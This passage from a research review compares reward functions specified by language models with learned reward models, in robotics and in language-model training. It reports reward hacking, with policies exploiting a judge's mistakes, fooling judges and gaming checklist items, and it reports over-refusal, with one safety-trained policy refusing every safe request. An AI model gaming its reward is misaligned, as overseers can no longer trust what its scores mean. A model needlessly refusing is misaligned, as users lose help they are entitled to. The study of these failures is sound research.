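PROF uses rewards specified by a language model, while ORIL learns a reward model by distinguishing an expert's behaviour from unlabelled behaviour. On nine datasets of simulated running and hopping, policies trained on PROF's rewards averaged 80.5, on a scale where an expert scores about 100, compared with 65.4 for ORIL's rewards and 76.9 for the benchmark's true reward. More than half of the gap between PROF and ORIL comes from one dataset, and ORIL did better on three of the nine. A simpler method, which rewards closeness to the expert's nearest recorded step,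 averaged 79.3.

All these methods used one expert demonstration and the same algorithm to train policies, but only PROF had a description of the task, and the results for the other methods come from an earlier paper. The training algorithm avoids actions that are missing from the data, so the policy has little chance to exploit mistakes in the reward. The results may not hold for a policy that explores.

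Even so, the reward code showed signs of overoptimisation. Results were best after one revision on the running tasks and after two in a set of mazes, and got worse with further revisions. Sun and colleagues keep all the earlier candidates, so the best candidate's score can't fall from one revision to the next. The extra revisions therefore produced code that ranked the expert at least as highly but trained worse policies.

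### How large the gains are when conditions change

Chen and colleagues created three variants of the Ant task by reversing the order of the input variables, roughly halving gravity, or requiring the robot to run backwards. ELEMENTAL outperformed Eureka by 42%, 34% and 65% on these variants, respectively, or 47% on average, compared with 23% on the original task. The paper's headline figure of 41.3% includes the original task.

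GPT-4o had probably seen the standard Isaac rewards in pretraining, and that exposure would help Eureka less on unfamiliar versions of the tasks. But these tests don't show how well a finished reward transfers. A reward fitted to forward running could not have trained a robot to run backwards, so ELEMENTAL must have had new demonstrations for that version. Plain inverse reinforcement learning wasn't tested on any of the three versions.

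Ni and colleagues moved their trained policies to a real robot arm without further training. On the drawer, dial and hammer tasks, CoRe's success rate fell from 88% in simulation to 80%, RL-VLM-F's from 68% to 48%, and Eureka's from 53% to 38%. CoRe's lead over RL-VLM-F grew from 20 points to 32. Each figure comes from 20 attempts per task. The rewards were used only for training in simulation, so the robot trials test the resulting policies in a new setting.

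*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) comes closest to testing a reward itself under distribution shift. A reward learned from demonstrations of packing a paintbrush does not reliably score modelling clay. To handle new objects without changing the reward's weights, GIFT has GPT-4o compare the demonstrations with ordinary robot movements and describe the user's aim, such as "pack art supplies". GPT-4o then classifies each new object by whether it serves that aim. If the clay does, GIFT gives the original reward function the same scene with a paintbrush in place of the clay. If an object does not serve the aim, GIFT treats it as a distraction.

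The researchers measured how often the adapted reward picked the attempt that a simulated user would prefer, on tasks with more than 50 unseen objects. GIFT's accuracy was about 20% higher than the next best method's on packing a bag and filling a drawer, and about 7% higher on carrying a mug and sweeping up a spill. The other methods matched objects by appearance, by the similarity of their descriptions, or by asking GPT-4o without stating the aim. Matching by appearance confused a paintbrush with a scrubber, and matching by description confused it with a toothbrush.

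Every method used the same frozen reward, so the experiment isolates the matching step. But it left out both the learned reward without adaptation and a reward that GPT-4o specified from the stated aim. Amin and colleagues also measured how attempts were ordered and didn't train a policy on the adapted reward, so it is unknown whether a policy would exploit the substitutions.

| Study | Comparison | Labels or demonstrations | Main result | Under changed conditions |
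|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Eureka* | LLM-written code against human-written rewards | none | equal or better on all Isaac tasks and 15 of 20 Dexterity tasks | – |
| Qian and colleagues | two-part against ordinary LLM-written code | none | ratings of 4.64 against 3.46, and 4.47 against 1.70 | – |
| Klissarov and colleagues | reward fitted to a model's preferences against the model's scores and code | comparisons labelled by the model | only the fitted reward worked in all four domains | – |
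| Ni and colleagues | RL-VLM-F (fitted) against Eureka (code) | 5,000 labels from a model | 56.8% against 75.5% on solid objects, but better on cloth, rope and water | real arm: 48% against 38% |
| Ni and colleagues | CoRe (both kinds) against Eureka | 500 labels from a model | 99.0% against 75.5% on solid objects | real arm: 80% against 38% |
| Chen and colleagues | Eureka against plain inverse reinforcement learning | none against 5 demonstrations | Eureka better on 7 of 9 tasks | – |
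| Chen and colleagues | ELEMENTAL against Eureka | 5 demonstrations against none | 42% better | 47% better |
| Sun and colleagues | PROF (ranked code) against ORIL (fitted) | 1 demonstration | 80.5 against 65.4 | – |
| Amin and colleagues | learned reward adapted by stated aim against other matching methods | demonstrations | – | 7% to 20% more accurate |

### A hand-written reward that did not match the goal

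Most of these studies score policies with the simulator's reward or success test and treat any disagreement with it as a mistake. Yu examined the disagreements on the lander. Rankings from two Gemini models matched the game's reward essentially every time when one craft had crashed and the other hadn't, but only 62% to 66% of the time when one had come to rest and the other had run out of time.

In 76% of those time-outs, the craft was standing still on both legs but got no landing bonus because its engines were still firing slightly. The judges' instructions were to prefer a craft that came to rest on the pad, with no mention of the engines, so their choices were reasonable under those instructions.

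The mismatch doesn't explain every disagreement, because both models were also close to chance accuracy on pairs with nearly equal rewards. An earlier version of the descriptions wrongly called the stationary craft "still flying", but correcting this made no measurable difference to accuracy. This is a little surprising if the judges' choices depended on the craft having visibly landed.

The finding matters for any comparison that uses a hand-written reward as gold. A reward model fitted to labels from the game's formula can learn the rule about engines, while a prompted model has no access to it. Scoring both with that formula then penalises the prompted model for following its instructions. Kwon and colleagues' negotiation study had the opposite bias, because the explanations in GPT-3's prompt repeated the wording of the gold rule. Before using a hand-written reward as gold, researchers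 should read a sample of the pairs on which it disagrees with the judge, then either add the missing rule to the prompt or remove it from the gold reward.

Yu also trained policies on a judge's comparisons, with an extra requirement, missing from the hand-written reward, that the craft finish on the left half of the pad. Before training, the judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, chose the correct landing in 98% of pairs with one craft on each half. But in the first five runs, every attempt ended in a crash. A new policy crashes almost every time, so the judge had to compare crashes, using descriptions that didn't include the craft's speed.

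After Yu added the speed and whether the legs were touching the ground, 99% of the attempts that didn't crash ended on the left, compared with 52% for policies trained on the hand-written reward. But only 27% of attempts landed, compared with 81% under the hand-written reward and 92% with error-free comparisons. The judge was still right on only 53% of pairs of similar crashes. Tests of a judge before training should therefore include the failures of an untrained policy as well as the hoped-for successes.

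## Comparisons in training language models

The robot and game studies never tested a prompted reward against one fitted to people's comparisons. Since 2023, researchers who train language models have come closer to doing so, because they can reuse large public collections of human comparisons and have people judge the trained policies. Many later studies use another language model to judge the policies, which makes their results harder to trust.

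### The same pairs labelled twice

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) had a large version of Google's PaLM 2 relabel pairs of responses that people had already compared. They fitted one reward model to the human labels and another to PaLM 2's, then trained a policy with each. All the reward models and policies started from the smallest PaLM 2, so the two runs differed only in the source of the labels. People judged the results.

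| Task | Measure | Fine-tuned starting model | Human labels | PaLM 2's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | wins against the starting model | – | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful conversation | wins against the starting model | – | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless conversation | harmless responses | 64% | 76% | 88% |

In direct comparisons, raters preferred the policy trained on PaLM 2's labels to the one trained on human labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful conversation, neither a significant difference. Because the runs were closely matched and the raters were human, this is good evidence that a language model's labels can replace human ones on everyday tasks. Lee and colleagues estimate that the model's labels cost less than a tenth as much. The harmlessness result is weaker evidence because raters marked only whether each response was harmful, and a policy can do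 well on that measure by being unhelpful.

PaLM 2 agreed with the human labels on 78% of the summary pairs, while people agree with each other on 73% to 77% of pairs in the same dataset. But the researchers tested PaLM 2 only on pairs where the human labeller had been confident, which are probably easier.

The smallest PaLM 2 agreed with people on 62.7% of pairs, 15 points less than the large labeller. A policy trained with the smallest model's labels still beat the starting model 68% of the time, not significantly less than the 71% for a policy trained with the large labeller's. One would expect such a small difference if many of the smallest model's extra errors were random and cancelled out in fitting.

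Lee and colleagues also tried leaving out the fitted reward model. During training, the smallest PaLM 2 scored each response from 1 to 10, and the reward was the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. A response with a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8 gets 7.4, which the researchers then rescaled. On summaries, the resulting policy beat the starting model 74% of the time. It also won 60% of direct comparisons with a policy trained using a reward model fitted to the same small model's labels. The researchers suggest that the fitted reward did worse because fitting loses information and because the reward becomes outdated as the policy changes. But the prompt also changed, from comparing responses to scoring them, so the test doesn't isolate either cause.

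### Rules for when to refuse

A chatbot that refuses everything is perfectly harmless, so a test of safety training also has to count needless refusals. At OpenAI, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, measured both. Their reward has a learned part and an LLM-specified part:

R = (score from a reward model fitted to human comparisons of helpfulness) + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

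Each φ is a language model's estimate of the probability that the response has some property, such as containing a short apology or being judgemental towards the user. About 20 of them apply to each type of request. To set the weights w, the researchers had a language model write an ideal response and several worse ones for each of 6,700 prompts, then minimised

loss = max(0, 1 + R(worse response) − R(better response))

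If an ideal refusal scores 2.0 and a judgemental one scores 1.6, the loss is 0.6, and it reaches zero once the gap is at least 1. The only new human labels were for 518 responses, and the researchers used them to tune the grader's prompts.

The comparison reward model was trained on human safety ratings as well as the helpfulness data. Annotators who knew the rules well rated four responses to each of the same prompts on a scale from 1 to 7. Members of the research team then judged the policies' responses to 353 other prompts without knowing which policy had produced each response.

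| Reward | Responses with no unsafe content | Safe requests answered | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rules and a language model as grader | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 is 2ab/(a + b), where a and b are the two percentages. The rules gave the best F1, though the policy with human ratings was safer. A developer should prefer the human ratings if they consider one percentage point of unsafe responses worse than about 4.5 points of needless refusals. The policy with no safety data also has a higher F1 than the one with human ratings, a ranking many developers would not accept.

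Gaps in the human data caused much of the over-refusal. The first policy trained on this data refused every safe request in the evaluation set, because the comparisons included too few refusals ranked low. The researchers fixed the data before producing the results in the table. The study is therefore good evidence that written rules are easier to get right than a set of labels, but weaker evidence about what well-chosen labels could achieve. The rules also need a capable grader. The largest grader judged the properties correctly 93.6% of the time, and the smallest 43.8%.

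### Checklists against reward models

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) set LLM-specified rewards against strong public reward models in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. Their checklists are rubrics, and the procedure has four steps:

1. For each of 130,000 real user requests, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct reads responses of varying quality and writes a checklist of the ways a response could fail, with a weight for each item.
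2. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, writes two responses to the request.
3. The 72-billion-parameter model scores each response on each item from 0 to 100. It does this 25 times, and the scores are averaged. If code can check an item, the code's verdict counts for half.
4. The researchers keep the 40% of pairs with the largest gap on any one item, then use DPO to train the policy towards the response with the higher weighted average.

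The rival methods also trained the policy with DPO on pairs of its own responses, but chose the preferred response differently. One used Skywork and another used ArmoRM, both reward models fitted to preferences. Two others used the same 72-billion-parameter judge without checklists. The judge gave either one overall score or separate scores for four fixed qualities, such as truthfulness.

| Source of the labels | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
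|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 82.6 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 76.0 | 82.0 | 79.4 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM, 8 billion | 76.0 | 83.5 | 81.2 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Judge, one overall score | 75.2 | 76.1 | 81.5 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Judge, four fixed qualities | 74.6 | 80.0 | 80.8 | 52.8 | 33.7 |
| Judge with checklists | 78.6 | 84.1 | 84.4 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

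IFEval uses programs to check whether responses follow precise instructions, such as word limits. InFoBench and FollowBench measure how many of a request's requirements a response meets. In Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, a language model compares the policy's responses with another model's. Skywork's IFEval figure appears to be an error, since the four scores it is based on average 76.4.

Only checklist training improved on the starting policy in every column. The judge's size alone can't explain this, because training with a single overall score from the same judge made the policy slightly worse on all five benchmarks. In one example of what the checklist adds, the policy was asked to translate a greeting into Spanish and produced one correct translation and one jumble of several languages. The judge gave both 100 when it scored them overall, but with the checklist it gave the correct translation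 95 and the jumble 0.

Size may still have contributed, since the judge was nearly three times as large as Skywork and nine times as large as ArmoRM. Viswanathan and colleagues didn't test a small judge with checklists. How the model writes the checklist also matters. When it wrote one without seeing any responses to the request, the policy scored 76.9 on IFEval, slightly below its score before training, though it did as well as before on InFoBench.

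The three benchmarks on which checklists came first all measure whether a response does what the request specifies, which is what a checklist spells out. Skywork came first on the two general benchmarks. It kept its lead on AlpacaEval after a correction for length, scoring 41.5 against 37.1 for checklists. The AlpacaEval results show that Chen and colleagues overstate the finding when they cite this study, in their survey of rubrics, as evidence that checklists "consistently" outperform reward models that return a single number.

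Both reward models came ready-made, and neither had been trained on comparisons of this policy's responses to these requests. A fairer test would have included a reward model trained on such comparisons, labelled by people or by the 72-billion-parameter judge. The study also used every reward only to label pairs in advance, so its results don't show which reward would hold up better while a policy was learning to exploit it.

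Some of the differences are small. The researchers note that IFEval scores vary moderately from one trained model to another, so a gain of 1.3 points is weak evidence. Checklists improved two other instruction-tuned models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, but for the plain pretrained Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary fine-tuning did better on FollowBench. Checklist grading also takes a lot of computation. It took about four days on a machine with eight H100 processors, or 40 hours with five scores per item instead of 25.

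In *CARE*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) used 9,000 of these checklists as a reward during reinforcement learning and measured each policy's win rate against reference responses from GPT-4.1. With fixed checklists, the win rate did not keep improving over 300 training steps. It kept improving with their own method, which rewrites an item when a high-scoring response seems to exploit it. Their baselines did not include a learned reward model, so the experiment does not show whether fixed checklists stop working sooner than learned reward models do.

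### What rubrics add to a plain score

Other studies of rubrics usually compare a judge that has a rubric with the same judge without one. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning on about 3,500 medical prompts from HealthBench and tested it on 1,000 others.

| Reward from the judge | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
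| One rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| The same, with a reference answer to compare against | 31.7% |
| Rating guided by a rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rating guided by a rubric, written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rating guided by a rubric written by people | 34.8% |

Adding either a reference answer or a rubric raised scores by about 8 points, and adding both raised them by 12. Much of a rubric's value can therefore come from the expert knowledge that goes into it. A language model given a good answer wrote rubrics about as useful as those written by people.

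*Check Your Work* (Cook, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) compares a checklist method with reward models that give one overall score. The method gives more weight to the checklist items that best separate the responses to a prompt. With Qwen3-8B, Cook and colleagues report an 11.8% improvement in win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 and better results than the reward models. Skywork's clear win on AlpacaEval may therefore not hold for other checklist methods. But Yang and colleagues found that a similar weighting slightly lowered gold scores in long training runs, so the benefit may not last under heavy optimisation.

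### Fitted and prompted versions of the same model

Few studies compare the two kinds of reward using the same pretrained model. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) comes closest, and its judges and policies have 4 billion parameters. One set of judges received extra training for the task, while the other was used as downloaded. A gold judge rated the policies on the Elo scale used in chess, where a lead of 400 points means winning ten times as often as losing.

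| Judge's output | Policy's peak rating, trained judge | Policy's peak rating, untrained judge |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 961 | 476 |
| Reasoning, then answer | 803 | higher than 476 |

The gap of 485 points in the first row corresponds to winning about 94% of comparisons, so training the judge helped a great deal. With reasoning judges, though, the advantage didn't last. By step 460, the policy trained with the trained judge had fallen from 803 to 501, while the one trained with the untrained judge was at 542. The trained judge was therefore the better choice if each run was stopped at its best point, but not if the runs were compared only at the end.

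The evidence on unfamiliar prompts is about the accuracy of reward models, not the policies trained with them. *GRAM* (2025) found that conventional reward models were more accurate than generative ones on 1,000 test pairs from a familiar source, but less accurate on 3,000 pairs from elsewhere. This favours reward models that produce their verdict as text, but because both kinds had been trained, it doesn't show that prompting a language model without such training would work as well.

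The type of reward model made little difference in *SHE* (2025), which trains a model to judge whether products match a shopper's search. The paper reports an F1 of 77.3 with a conventional reward model, 77.7 with a generative one and 77.0 with neither.

### Benchmark accuracy and trained policies

Training a policy with every candidate reward takes a lot of compute, so developers often compare rewards on a benchmark instead. *RewardBench* (2024), the collection of response pairs mentioned earlier, was the first widely used one. *RewardBench 2* made the task harder by giving most questions four responses, only one of them correct, so guessing scores 25%. The table compares the top reward model on *RewardBench 2* with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a prompted judge that was strong in mid-2025.

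| Kind of question | Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion parameters | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Precise instructions | 66.3 | 61.9 |
| Mathematics | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 88.1 |
| Staying on topic | 98.4 | 80.5 |
| Several right answers | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| Average | 84.1 | 79.5 |

The small fitted model was better overall, but the prompted judge was much better at mathematics, probably because it can work through a problem before choosing. Newer judges would probably score higher.

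A reward model's benchmark score predicts its performance better in some uses than in others. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark average had a correlation of 0.87 with performance at picking the best of 16 responses. The link was much weaker when the researchers used 17 of the models to train policies. This is unsurprising, because picking from a fixed set of responses closely resembles the benchmark, while training changes the responses. None of the 17 was a prompted judge, so the experiment can't show how well benchmark scores predict the performance of policies trained with judges.

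*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) even found that, among the top models, higher scores on the original RewardBench went with worse trained policies. One possible reason is that developers had tuned their models to the benchmark. *OpenReward* (2025) found that some judges that reason before scoring, including RM-R1, had training data that overlapped substantially with RewardBench's test cases. In the checklist study, too, the checklist reward was right on 88.5% of RewardBench's reasoning questions and Skywork on 98.1%, but the policy trained with the checklist reward followed instructions better.

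Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested prompted judges directly in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*. They trained two small policies on medical and scientific questions, using Qwen2.5-3B or GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, and changed one detail of the judging at a time.

In one test, the judge rated each criterion from 0 to 10 instead of answering true or false. With GPT-OSS-20B, ratings made the judge's verdicts less accurate in all four settings but produced better policies in seven of eight comparisons. The policies may have improved because ratings reduced the share of ties in every setting. When two responses tie, training gets no signal about which is better. If six of eight responses earn 0.8, one earns 0.6 and one earns 0, then 15 of the 28 possible pairs are tied. The result fits the earlier finding that a reward needs to spread its scores as well as order them correctly.

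Other changes affected the judge's accuracy and the quality of the trained policy in the same direction. Giving the verdict before the explanation produced the best policy in 12 of 16 settings and usually made the judge more accurate. Checking all the criteria in one call saved computation but reduced accuracy in seven of eight settings, and more often than not produced a worse policy. Many of the differences between policies were about as large as the variation between repeated runs, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single result.

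### Similar models as trainer and examiner

Several of these studies use a grader that resembles the training judge and may therefore share its mistakes. In *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), reinforcement learning raised a policy's score from 26.1% to 71.7% on questions it had not seen, but GPT-OSS-20B graded the responses under the same kind of rubric that had supplied the reward. Because the questions were new, the policy can't have memorised the answers, but it may have learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

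The same doubt applies to the results of Gunjal and colleagues, who used GPT-4o-mini both to train and to grade. Physicians wrote HealthBench's rubrics, so the grading depends less on the model's own judgment, but Mahmoud and colleagues showed how often this model marks unmet criteria as met. The policy's improvement on GPQA is stronger evidence because GPQA consists of multiple-choice science questions with known answers. Rubrics beat plain ratings by up to 7% in relative terms on GPQA, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

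Zhang and colleagues used two judges, Qwen and GPT-OSS-20B, and graded their policies with GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model from the same family as the second. Ratings beat true-or-false verdicts in seven of eight comparisons with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, but in only three of eight with Qwen. GPT-OSS-20B may be better at using a ten-point scale. Another possible explanation is that ratings convey a judge's preferences in more detail, which helps most when the grader has similar preferences.

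A grader from another company reduces this risk, and several studies now use one. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* keeps the policy, data and training settings fixed, changes only the reward judge, and has GPT-4o grade the results. A grader from another company will still have any biases that most language models share, such as the preference for flattery described earlier. Liu and colleagues also found that a policy could fool judges in both its training setup and a public benchmark.

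Mu and colleagues acknowledged that the same language model had supplied the reward and part of the evaluation, and they checked their automated results with human graders. The rule-based policy ranked first in both evaluations, with an F1 of 94.4 from the automated graders and 97.1 from the human graders. The human graders belonged to the team that had developed the method, so they probably shared the team's idea of a good refusal, but they could not have shared the automated grader's technical mistakes.

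### Whose preferences each reward captures

A reward fitted to human labels depends on who supplied the labels and what instructions they followed. For one experiment, Mu and colleagues had annotators rank responses to users who mentioned self-harm. Some annotators favoured responses that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which does not help users in other countries. If most annotators did this, the fitted reward would favour the US number for every user.

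A developer could correct this in a prompted judge by adding a one-sentence instruction to match the hotline to the user's country, but someone first has to notice the problem. Until then, the judge follows the defaults set by its training and by whoever wrote the prompt. Lee and colleagues warn that training on a language model's labels can pass its biases on to the policy and amplify them. They recommend expert human labellers for medicine, law and employment.

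*Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) analyses mathematically how much the difference between a judge's preferences and those of a target group of people harms the resulting policy. As with human labellers, consistent errors do more harm than random ones. If a judge regularly favours formal answers for users who prefer informal ones, the fitted reward will also favour formal answers.

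Actively selecting which pairs to label can make this worse. Suppose the judge is wrong only about pairs that differ in formality, which make up 10% of a random sample. If active selection picks pairs whose rewards are uncertain, and half of those differ in formality, the biased labels rise from 10% to 50% of the data.

A small number of labels from the right people might correct a language model's cheap but biased labels. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes recent work that combines the two kinds of label and proves conditions under which the combination recovers people's preferences. Combining them may take some care in practice, since Lee and colleagues did no better by simply mixing human labels with PaLM 2's than by using human labels alone.

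These comparisons provide little direct evidence about people whom a general model represents badly. None of them breaks down its main results by country, language or group, and the checklist study removed all conversations that weren't in English. The medical rubrics provide some indirect evidence. They trained better policies when the language model was given a reference answer, which suggests that the model's default criteria for a good answer differed from the experts', but experts' views are unusually well documented compared with those of other groups.

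To test this directly, researchers could collect comparisons from one such group and hold some back. They could then check whether a reward model fitted to the remaining comparisons predicts the held-back choices better than a judge given the group's own description of what it wants. They would also need to train a policy on each reward and have members of the group evaluate the results.
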